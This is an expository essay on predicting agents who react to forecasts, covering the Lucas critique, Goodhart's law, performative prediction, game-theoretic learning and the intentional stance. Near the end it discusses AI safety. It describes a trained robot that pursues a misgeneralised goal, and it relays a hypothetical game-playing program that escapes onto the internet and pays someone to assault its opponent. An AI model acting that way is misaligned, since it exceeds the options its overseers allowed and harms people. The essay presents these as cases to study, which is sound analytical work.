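Lucas praised the record of econometric forecasters and wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts. The forecasters achieved this record partly by ignoring their own theory. When a model's forecasts had been too high for several quarters, they lowered the constant in the equation by the average error. In the unemployment example, a forecaster who adjusted the constant this way would raise it from 6 to 8 soon after expectations changed, and would then forecast well for as long as expectations stayed at 6%.

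A model that forecasts well from quarter to quarter can still be useless for comparing policies over decades. Suppose that the constant moves by a random amount each year, independently of earlier moves. The typical accumulated error then grows with the square root of time, so after 25 years it is five times what it was after one. Such a model can also fail in the short run. Lucas pointed out that if a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, people will immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income, because their long-term income has hardly changed.

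His remedy was to estimate how the numbers in an econometric model depend on the policy rule. He thought this feasible only for rules that the government announces and people understand. If the government makes a series of unexplained decisions, people will gradually work out what they can, in a way that no outsider can predict. A forecaster can hope to predict people's responses to a new rule only if he and they have the same idea of what it is. This demanding condition also applies outside economics. The railway can work out how a rational commuter would respond to a surcharge on the 7.42, but it can't predict this commuter's response if she thinks the surcharge is a mistake that somebody will soon correct.

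### Goodhart's law in four variants

Lucas wrote about people who adjust to a policy. In their paper on Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant also include failures in which nobody adjusts. They consider a regulator, meaning anyone who uses a measurable proxy to pursue a goal, and distinguish four ways that pushing the proxy up can break its relation to the goal.

| Variant | How the relation fails | Example | Does a background condition change? |
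|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors | Last month's most punctual commuters are a little less punctual this month | No |
| Extremal | Selection reaches extreme values, where the relation is different | Wind speed and height are related in one way near the ground and in another high in the atmosphere | Sometimes |
| Causal | The regulator's own action alters the links between proxy and goal | A teacher drills pupils in test technique, and their scores on two different tests no longer agree so closely | Yes |
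| Adversarial | Other people, with aims of their own, act on the proxy or on the regulator's choice of it | People breed cobras to collect the reward for dead ones | Yes |

The extremal variant has two forms. In the first, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the regulator has simplified it, perhaps by fitting a straight line to a nearly straight stretch of a curve. No background condition has changed, and more data from outside the usual range would correct the error. In the second, a different process takes over beyond some threshold. Data that stop short of the threshold are equally consistent with both forms.

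The unemployment example comes closest to the causal variant. Inflation had lowered unemployment by surprising workers, and the government removes that surprise by raising inflation on purpose. Workers only need to notice that prices are rising faster, and they may not even know that the policy exists. Unlike cobra breeders, who are trying to profit from the reward, they are not trying to defeat the policy.

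### When pushing harder does harm

The harm from the regressional variant of Goodhart's law depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when a measure equals the true goal plus an independent error and one accepts only higher and higher scores. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the extra selection achieves nothing, and a strong one if it makes the outcome worse.

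A small example shows the reason for the difference. Suppose candidates vary in true quality between 0 and 1, and a test adds an error that can be much larger. A candidate who scores 11 had an error of 10 if her quality is 1, and an error of 11 if it is 0. The rarer an error of 11 is compared with an error of 10, the stronger the evidence that her quality is 1 rather than 0. The table shows how many times more likely a candidate of quality 1 is than one of quality 0 to get each score, for three kinds of error.

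| Distribution of the errors | Score of 2 | Score of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | about 36,000 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, with frequency falling as the cube of the error's size | 8 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality. With exponential errors, a score of 11 is no better evidence than a score of 2, so raising the pass mark above 2 does not select better candidates. With power-law errors, very large errors are not much rarer than large ones. An extreme score is then mainly evidence of luck, and raising the pass mark from 2 to 11 selects worse candidates.

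A proxy can therefore look excellent in ordinary use and still be dangerous under strong selection. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. At a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is about the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

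These results assume that the distribution of errors stays the same, so the harm can occur without any change in background conditions. But the regulator faces a similar problem, because extreme errors are rare. A few hundred ordinary cases may contain none, and the regulator then cannot tell from the record how thick the tail is.

### People who alter the data that score them

Goodhart returned to the subject with the economist Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). They consider a statistician who estimates a formula from unmanipulated data, then applies it to people who know the formula and can alter their own figures at a cost. The statistician knows this cost, so he can calculate how much they will alter their figures.

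In an invented example, a lender has found that the monthly repayment an applicant can afford, in hundreds of pounds, is 2 + 0.5 × x, where x is her bank balance in thousands. Once applicants learn this, they can borrow from relatives to inflate the balance for a few weeks. Adding m thousand raises the lender's estimate by 0.5 × m, but it takes trouble and favours that applicants consider as bad as lowering the estimate by 0.125 × m². The net benefit is greatest when m = 2, so everyone adds £2,000 to the balance, and the lender overestimates what each applicant can afford by £100 a month.

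More generally, if the weight on x is b and the cost is (c/2) × m², each person adds b/c and the overestimate is b²/c. When the formula uses several figures and the cost of altering each is the same, the overestimate is the sum of the squared weights, divided by c. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, already keeps that sum small, though its purpose is to stop a formula from fitting chance patterns in the data.

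The lender can correct the error by lowering the constant from 2 to 1. If instead the cost of inflating the figure depends on the percentage added, people with larger balances add more, and the lender has to reduce the weight. Say that people overstate the balance by 40% times the weight, which is 20% when the weight is 0.5. The right weight is then about 0.43, at which people overstate by about 17%, because 0.43 × 1.17 is roughly 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 1.2 would overcorrect, because people overstate by less when the weight is lower. Hennessy and Goodhart's general procedure follows the same reasoning. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how people would respond to it and alters the clean data accordingly, then chooses the formula that predicts best on the altered data.

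If a statistician skips this step, the usual check of setting aside part of the data and seeing how well the formula predicts it won't reveal the mistake, because that part is just as clean as the rest.

The correction restores accuracy but does not stop the manipulation. After the lender lowers the constant, all applicants still go to the trouble of adding 2 to their balances. Nobody gains by it, but anyone who didn't do it would score too low.

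The assumption that the lender knows the cost is a strong one. Suppose half the applicants have no relatives to borrow from and the other half behave as before. The average overestimate is then 0.5 points, and subtracting that from every score makes the first group's scores half a point too low and leaves the second group's half a point too high. To correct both, the lender would have to find out who has helpful relatives, a background condition that did not need to be in the clean data.

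### Do preferences and technology stay fixed?

Lucas's followers aim to build models on things that policy does not alter, so they start from preferences (what people want) and technology (what firms can produce from given inputs). From these they calculate what people would do under any proposed rule. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues note in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (2015) that a leading textbook justifies such models partly on the grounds that they avoid the flaw Lucas identified.

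In practice the models contain more than preferences and technology. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that critics constantly attack two standard features, long-term wage contracts and Calvo pricing, as liable to change with policy. In Calvo pricing, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, a fixed fraction of firms, chosen at random, can change their prices in each period. If a quarter of firms can do so every three months, a price lasts a year on average. That may be reasonable at 2% inflation, but at 40% a firm that kept its price for a year would be selling far too cheaply, so it would surely change the price sooner. The fraction is therefore not autonomous, because it would change with policy, as the constant in the old Phillips curve did.

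Preferences and technology can change as well. Lucas mentioned that production methods shift as technology advances. If a railway closes a line for five years, some former passengers will come to like driving, and reopening the line on the old terms will not bring them all back. Haavelmo had allowed for this by treating autonomy as relative, since any set of relations might follow from a deeper set that holds under more changes. Models built on preferences and technology may well hold under more policy changes than the equations they replaced, but a new policy could still invalidate them.

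Lucas's opponents mostly accepted his logic but questioned whether it mattered in practice. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, quote the economist Franco Modigliani as having "no objection of principle" to the idea that people react to policy. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud thought that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly, and that Lucas's small models had shown only a possibility. Lucas and Sargent agreed that whether a given model still holds after a policy change is an empirical question.

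That concession seems right, because the syllogism establishes that decision rules will change, but not by how much. A policy change may alter the best decision so little, or so few people may notice it, that the old equation remains good enough. Economists have tested this on many historical relations, and the results depend partly on the methods they used.

Hungnes argues that predicting the effects of a new rule without a full theory of behaviour requires data from a period in which the rule changed at least once, and preferably more often. With a single change, an economist can always find a relation between policy and outcome that fits both the old rule and the new, and only a further change can show that the relation is wrong.

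Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), show that under some conditions economists can predict the effects of a new policy rule without having seen the rule change. They need only know the effects of past departures from the existing rule, both immediate surprises and news about later policy. Suppose a new rule would keep interest rates lower for two years after a rise in the price of oil. An economist can combine past surprises and announcements so that together they produce the same path of interest rates, then add up their measured effects on output and prices.

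The unemployment example shows why the record needs to include announcements. Each extra point of surprise inflation lowered unemployment by half a point. If the record also includes a few times when the government announced higher inflation in advance, people believed it, and unemployment stayed at 5%, the economist can correctly predict that a permanent and credible move to 6% inflation will not reduce unemployment. He doesn't need to measure expectations, because the record already shows what happened when announcements changed them.

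The method depends on two main conditions. First, effects must add up in proportion, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. This becomes less plausible the further the new rule is from anything in the record. Second, people must respond only to the present and expected future path of policy, not to the rule that produces it. Lucas's sellers violate the second condition because how they interpret a price rise depends on how erratic the general price level usually is. Two rules that led to the same path on one occasion could therefore produce different responses. An exact answer also requires the effects of news about every future date. Economists have measured only a few of these, so McKay and Wolf offer approximations for use with limited evidence.

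The announcements in such a record changed people's behaviour by changing their expectations. A published forecast can do the same, even when the forecaster has no policy to carry out.

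## Theory of predictions that reach the people predicted

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable public forecasts of an economy are impossible in principle. People who hear a forecast act on it and so change the outcome. If the forecaster adjusts the figure to allow for their reaction, they will react to the new figure too, and Morgenstern thought this would continue without end.

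The American sociologist Robert Merton distinguished two kinds of reflexive prediction. A self-defeating prophecy, which he called "suicidal", prevents the event it predicts, as when drivers who hear that a traffic jam is coming all take another road. A self-fulfilling prophecy, a term he coined, causes an event that would not otherwise have happened. In Merton's example, from 1948, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank fails because they rush to withdraw their money. Publishing a forecast therefore adds a new background condition. If nobody published forecasts during the period covered by a record of past behaviour, the record contains no evidence of how people respond to them.

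### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose a candidate in a two-way election would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a newspaper publishes one, some of her supporters stay at home when they think she is safe, and some opponents turn out to stop her. Suppose her share is 0.6 − 0.2p when the newspaper forecasts a share p. If it forecasts 54%, she gets 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.54, or 49.2%, and loses.

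If the newspaper had allowed for this and published 49.2%, she would have got 50.2%. If it had published 50.2% instead, she would have got just under 50%. Each revision is a fifth the size of the one before, so the forecasts converge on 50%, although the revisions never end, as Morgenstern feared. A forecast of 50% comes true after publication, because 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, showed that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists under quite general conditions. Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani about the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect it to be. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sums up their argument with a function R that gives the outcome for each published forecast. If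 R is continuous and bounded, some forecast P satisfies R(P) = P.

For a single vote share, a graph of the result against the forecast is enough to prove this. When the forecast is 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and when the forecast is 100%, the result cannot be higher. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the line on which the two are equal. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

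If the vote does not respond continuously to the published forecast, there may be no forecast that remains correct once published. Suppose the candidate gets 55% whenever the newspaper forecasts less than half the vote, and 45% whenever it forecasts half or more. Every forecast is then wrong. Real electorates are finite, so the response always moves in steps, but a step of one vote in a million hardly matters. A large jump requires many people to change their minds at the same threshold, which could happen at 50% because that share decides who wins.

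### What the forecaster has to know

The newspaper can find the 50% forecast only if it knows the formula 0.6 − 0.2p. This response function is itself a regularity that depends on background conditions, such as how much readers trust the newspaper. If half the voters ignore the forecast and vote as they would have without one, the result becomes 0.57 − 0.1p and the self-consistent forecast rises to 51.8%. If the newspaper still published 50%, she would get 52%.

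Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model each degree of belief has its own correct forecast, but forecasters might never find it. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strongly election polls draw voters towards the leading party or the one behind. A forecast also passes on some of what the forecaster knows, which can change people's behaviour. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

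How much a forecaster needs to know depends partly on whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a jam. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and if enough of them are hermits, their behaviour settles at the same level whatever forecast is published. A forecaster who could predict that level privately can then publish an accurate forecast without knowing how many people will believe it. This helps with daily traffic reports, but not with a single election, where voters have no chance to learn from their mistakes.

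Depositors are trackers, and there may be two self-consistent forecasts for their bank. If they expect 2% of deposits to leave, 2% may leave, and if they expect 90%, 90% may. A public forecast that everyone believes can then be right even where no private forecast would have been reliable, because publishing it settles what everyone expects. But the forecaster is then choosing the outcome, so the forecast's accuracy is little evidence that he understands depositors.

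### Models that change their own data

A forecast can also change people's behaviour even if they never hear it, because somebody else acts on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. Their theory covers computer models whose use changes the data later used to evaluate them.

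θ denotes the model's settings, and D(θ) denotes the data that result when that model is in use. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it produces, D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. If the bank retrains a stable model on the latest data, it gets the same model.

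Their example of a biased coin shows the difference most clearly, and it is retold here as lending with invented numbers. Half the applicants are risky and half are safe. If the bank forecasts a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky applicants default and 30% of the safe ones do. The forecast affects the interest rate, which in turn affects the default rate. For every ten percentage points the forecast is above or below 50%, the actual default rate rises or falls by two points.

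| Model | Forecast for risky applicants | Their actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The figures for safe applicants mirror these, so the errors are the same. If the bank starts with a forecast of 70% and retrains each year, its forecasts move to 74%, then 74.8%, and approach 75%, where they match the actual default rate. Yet the model with the smallest error exaggerates by forecasting 83%, which pushes the default rate up to only 77%. An outcome is easier to predict the closer its rate is to 0% or 100%, and up to a point this gain outweighs the loss from miscalibration.

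A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore have a reason to publish something other than the self-consistent forecast. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post about forecasters whose answers can influence the world, states this in its title. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which honest forecasts earn the most when they don't influence the outcome. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson discuss avoiding this problem in AI systems by leaving the forecast's influence on the outcome out of the calculation that adjusts the forecast. The bank's yearly retraining is similar, since it treats each year's default rates as given.

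### When retraining settles down, and where

Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below one, the distance shrinks to zero. The paper also shows that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is not met, sometimes by jumping back and forth forever.

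For a forecast of a single number judged by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less than the forecast. In the election it moves by a fifth as much. Suppose instead that the candidate gets 1.1 − 1.2p. A forecast of 50% is still self-consistent, but a newspaper that starts at 54% and then publishes the previous result each time will publish 45.2%, then 55.8%, moving further from 50% each time.

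The newspaper could fix this by moving only halfway towards each new result. Starting from 54%, it would publish 49.6% and then 50.04%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method based on the same idea, which adds a penalty to slow retraining and prevent large jumps. According to the survey, methods for reaching stability may favour models under which the data vary less, which can increase bias. Other researchers have therefore developed versions that protect underrepresented groups.

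Stability means only that retraining would change nothing further, so a stable choice can still be a bad one. In an invented example, a radio station decides how much airtime to give a song, from 0 to 1, and the song's popularity settles at 0.8 times its airtime. The station's gain is popularity times airtime, minus half the square of the airtime. For any given popularity, the best airtime equals that popularity. A station that starts at full airtime and keeps readjusting will therefore cut it to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards zero, which is the only stable choice. At zero the station gains nothing, which is the worst result of any airtime it could settle on, whereas keeping the song at full airtime would have gained it 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

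*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows, in an example with the same structure, that retraining leads to the worst possible model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. It also gives cases in which the best model is easy to compute but the stable one is arbitrarily worse. The difference between the two matters much less when the data respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that, if small changes in the data have only limited effects on the error, every stable model is within a distance proportional to ε of every optimal one.

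Performative prediction assumes that D, which describes how people respond to a model, never changes, so deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption would fail for a bank that retrains during a recession. Unlike Lucas's approach to policy, the theory also doesn't derive people's responses from what they want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this as the main difference between performative prediction and the other models it surveys, which start from people's utilities. Performative prediction requires only that the response be smooth. This makes it more general, but the bank can't use it to work out how applicants would respond to a model unlike any it has tried.

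Later work has mostly relaxed the mathematical conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), for example, makes the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its internal settings. In the original paper, Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on real credit records, but they had to assume a formula for how applicants would change their figures. The theorems therefore establish what happens if ε is small, but not how small it is for actual borrowers or voters.

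### An agent determined to prove the forecast wrong

If a commuter always does the opposite of what the railway tells her she will do, her response jumps from one choice to another as the forecast changes, and no definite forecast she hears can be right. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that keeping the forecast secret would not help if she knew everything the railway knows about her and about how people behave. She could then repeat its calculation, learn the prediction and do something else. If he is right, some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even when the forecast is kept secret.

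David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both sides have time to finish their calculations. The railway's calculation has to cover everything the commuter does before choosing, including her own calculation, and hers has to cover the railway's. Suppose each side needs one hour more than the other. However many hours the commuter has, the railway could have enough to predict her, and however many the railway has, she could have enough to defeat its prediction. It does not follow that both could have enough at once. In this case they could not, and only the side with more time can succeed.

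The reply seems correct, but it applies only to secret forecasts. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers a device designed to act against any prediction revealed to it, and notes that it is easy to show such a device is physically possible. One example is a lamp wired to light up when someone types "off" and to stay dark when someone types "on". Even in a world governed entirely by fixed laws, nobody could type in a correct prediction, although a bystander who saw what was typed would know at once what the lamp would do. The difficulty therefore comes from telling the agent the prediction. Secrecy removes most of this difficulty, since a real commuter cannot reconstruct the railway's calculation.

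Repeated forecasts can still be accurate in a weaker sense when the agent hears them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them. His standard for accuracy, outcome indistinguishability, roughly requires that no test in a chosen set can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecasts.

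The railway could meet such a standard even if the commuter takes the train only when it tells her that the chance she will do so is below 50%. Suppose it announces 49.9% on half the days and 50.1% on the others. She takes the train on half of all days, so a test that treats both figures as "about 50%" detects no error. A test that separated them would show that she always takes the train after the first announcement and never after the second. Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. A forecast that most depositors will withdraw their money could be accurate and still ruin a bank.

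### Agents who predict one another

Morgenstern illustrated his regress with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing to Dover by train and can get off early at Canterbury. His enemy Moriarty wants to get off wherever Holmes does, so each man's best choice depends on his prediction of the other's. Can two such agents learn to predict each other if they play the same game every day?

In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) argue that in some games rational players cannot predict each other's behavior. In their example, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, B wins if they differ, and the loser gives the winner a prize. If the prize is always a dollar, the game has one Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is best against the other's. In this equilibrium, each player chooses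 heads or tails with equal probability, and each can correctly predict the other's probabilities.

Foster and Young then vary the prizes. Matching heads wins A an ice cream cone and matching tails a milkshake, while B wins a coke or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes any of them. The argument is simplest for players who think only about the next round:

1. If B is certain to play heads and A predicts this, A will play heads too. If B predicts that, B will switch to tails. Two good predictors therefore cannot both be certain to play a particular side.
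2. At least one of them must be choosing at random. A rational player does so only when both sides offer exactly the same expected payoff.
3. Say that the first ten rounds lead B to give heads a 12.7% chance. For B to be indifferent, the values of the four prizes have to satisfy an exact equation containing that number.
4. The possible histories of play are countable, so B's prediction rule can produce only countably many such equations. If B's tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of them is zero.
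5. So in every round somebody makes a bad prediction.

The full theorem is harder to prove because players who care about the future might use more elaborate strategies. It concerns two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. Small random amounts are then added to the payoffs. For almost all of the resulting payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not go to zero. This holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn from what they observe.

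Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their players also start with beliefs about one another's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule, but they learn to predict in the long run. The difference is that Kalai and Lehrer require the starting beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using.

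Under this condition, A can learn B's strategy even after starting out almost certain that B was doing something else. Suppose B alternates heads and tails, and A initially gives that strategy a probability of one in a million and the remaining probability to B tossing a fair coin. Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of alternation. After 20 rounds the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after 30 the odds favour alternation by about a thousand to one. If A had initially given zero probability to alternation and everything resembling it, those probabilities would have stayed at zero however long B kept alternating.

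Rational players in the penny game cannot both satisfy the condition, except for a set of payoffs that has probability zero. Each might naturally believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown chance. But a player with that belief will almost always strictly prefer one side, and so will play heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. So neither plays with the fixed chance that the other assumes. Foster and Young use this example to illustrate the economist John Nachbar's argument that it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs without the same defect.

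Their own theorem shows that even knowing the true distribution of tastes would not help. A player could know how common every kind of opponent is and still assign the actual opponent a probability of zero, because no single point in a continuous range has a positive probability. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, Sandroni (1995) later worked out how far Kalai and Lehrer's condition can be weakened without losing convergence.

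Computer scientists have since constructed beliefs that do contain a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can consult about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. An ordinary program could not always predict programs that consult it, because one of them could act like Scriven's contrarian, asking for the prediction and doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this problem by answering some borderline questions at random. The 2025 paper shows that a computer could approach the required strategies through successive guesses, though it might never know when a guess was right.

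These constructions do not contradict Foster and Young, because only countably many games can be written as computer programs, and a player can give every item on a countable list a positive probability. A grain of truth is not always enough to bring players close to equilibrium, however. The 2016 paper shows that when players must also learn the rules of the game, a player who always takes the best action given current beliefs may never try the action that would correct those beliefs. Players do come close to equilibrium if they instead pick a hypothesis at random from their beliefs, act on it for a while and then pick again.

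Someone who only watches the game may find it easier to predict than the players do. Foster and Young point out that players can mispredict each other indefinitely while the overall share of heads follows a regular pattern. If each player assumes that the other will choose heads as often as in the past, and plays the best response, the long-run shares in matching pennies approach the equilibrium shares. With a dollar prize, an onlooker could safely forecast that about half the coins will show heads over a year, even if neither player could predict the next move.

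## Theory of predicting agents whose choices cannot be worked out in advance

A forecast that about half the coins will show heads over a year can't be used to predict how any particular coin will land. But people usually want to know what one agent will do next, often in circumstances it has never faced. They can seldom trace how the agent reaches its decisions, so they reason from what it wants and knows.

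### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone who takes the physical stance traces the electrical signals through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. Someone who takes the design stance follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine runs as intended. Dennett thought that the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. He thought a player's best hope was to treat the computer as a rational opponent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and to expect it to make the best move.

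A forecaster who takes what Dennett called the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and aims to a system and assumes that it will act sensibly on them, without analysing its workings. Dennett did not claim in this paper that the computer really has beliefs. The predictions are the same whether the forecaster speaks of the computer's beliefs or its stored information, and he can switch to another stance whenever it works better.

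Dennett's rules for prediction in *True Believers* (1981) start from what an agent ought to believe and want. The forecaster assumes that the agent believes the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn, and that it has ordinary desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort. The forecaster also assumes at first that the agent is perfectly rational, and lowers this estimate when its behaviour gives reason to.

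Suppose the commuter reaches the platform and sees a notice that the 7.42 is cancelled. Her record of 200 journeys contains no such day, so the rule of succession cannot predict what she will do. A forecaster who assumes that she can read the notice and wants to be at work by nine will predict that she looks for a bus. The intentional stance can therefore produce forecasts for conditions absent from the record, provided the forecaster is right about the agent's beliefs and aims.

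Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". They can fail because the forecaster is wrong about what the agent knows or wants, because several actions are equally good, or because the agent's design has a flaw. They can also fail because the agent is better than the forecaster at finding good moves.

A failed prediction may not show the forecaster which assumption about the agent was wrong. Dennett observed that people first suppose that the agent had not heard, had not seen or wanted something else, and only later doubt that it is rational. If a commuter unexpectedly stays on the platform after her train is cancelled, she may have missed the notice, or she may have been glad of an excuse to be late. Both explanations fit what she did, but they lead to different forecasts for the next cancellation.

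### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better chess than the people who built it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site about AI, explains why its programmers could not predict its moves unaided. Anyone able to predict them could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Programmers who want a program to play better than they do must therefore give up being able to predict its exact moves.

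Vingean uncertainty, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means being unable to predict a capable agent's particular actions while being fairly confident of the outcome it will bring about. For example, people may be unable to predict a game-playing program's moves, but the stronger the program becomes, the more confident they can be that it will win.

A weak player can be confident that Deep Blue will beat him, but this confidence doesn't come from his predictions about its moves. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and the player, who can't tell which is best, gives each a 5% chance. He would give the same chances to a machine that chose its moves by rolling a twenty-sided die, but he would expect to beat that machine and lose to Deep Blue. If Deep Blue made a strange move, he would probably have missed its point, but a strange move chosen by the die would probably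 be a blunder. He can expect different outcomes from the same move probabilities because he lacks the time to work out where each move leads.

A reader of the Arbital entry correctly objected that one could predict Deep Blue exactly by carrying out all its computations on paper. This would take impossibly long, so the principle applies only to forecasters with limited time. Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven depended on time in the same way. The principle also fails in games simple enough for people to play perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect noughts-and-crosses player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

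In an essay on AI safety, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for a stronger limit that does not depend on the forecaster being the weaker player:

1. No intelligent system can know with certainty how it will decide before it has deliberated.
2. If a simple procedure could predict a sufficiently intelligent agent with certainty, the agent could run the procedure on itself and know its decision in advance.
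3. So no such procedure exists.

They base the first premise on intuition and concede that the argument fails for predictions that are merely probable. For example, a person can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that she won't have ice cream for dinner. Nearly all forecasts of what agents will do are also merely probable, so the argument does not rule them out.

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether running it is safe. The same reasoning shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators because they only have to predict the behaviour of the particular program they are building.

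### What a forecast of the outcome depends on

Like the forecast of the commuter's arrival time, a forecast that Deep Blue will win depends on background conditions. The agent's aim, competence and available options must all stay the same.

If somebody reversed a sign in the part of Deep Blue's program that scores positions, the machine would search for moves that lose. A forecast that it would win would be badly wrong, and the error would grow with the machine's ability. Deep Blue's programmers could rely on its goal because they had written it.

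Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the developers of most current AI systems are not in this position, because the systems acquire their aims in training. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. When somebody gives it red paint outside the maze, it paints the floor red. It had learned to seek red ground, and in the maze it could only get that by finding the square. The lack of paint was a background condition that never varied during training, so success in the maze was equally good evidence that the robot sought the square or any red ground. Defining the robot's aim as whatever it tends to bring about would not help a forecaster, because he would have to predict its behaviour with the paint before he could know its aim.

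Competence depends on the task and the opponent. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, and won the second only after IBM had improved it. On a board with an extra column, its stored openings would be useless and a good club player might beat it. Similarly, the commuter easily finds another route in her own city but might not in a foreign one.

When an agent's options shrink, it may no longer be able to reach its goal. If the trains and buses both stop, the commuter will not be at her desk by nine. When an agent gains new options, it may still reach its goal, but the forecaster's other predictions can all fail. A hypothetical example on Arbital involves a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. A forecast that the program would not lose would still be correct, but a forecast that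 the game would end peacefully would be wrong.

A forecaster often cannot check whether an agent has gained new options, because an agent that knows more than he does may have options he would not recognise. Arbital gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but he would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house, because he does not know the facts that explain why it works.

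### Many aims fit the same actions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a forecaster cannot discover an agent's aim from its behaviour unless he also makes assumptions about how rational it is. This holds even if he knows what the agent would do in every situation. Watching an agent in many different situations is therefore not enough to discover its aim, although the paint in the robot example suggests that it could be.

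They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the agent wants. A planner p turns R into a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. The observer knows the policy and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Three extreme pairs fit the commuter's behaviour perfectly:

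| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does, such as take the 7.42 on a working morning | She picks the action she likes best |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She picks the action she likes least |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that makes her do what she does |
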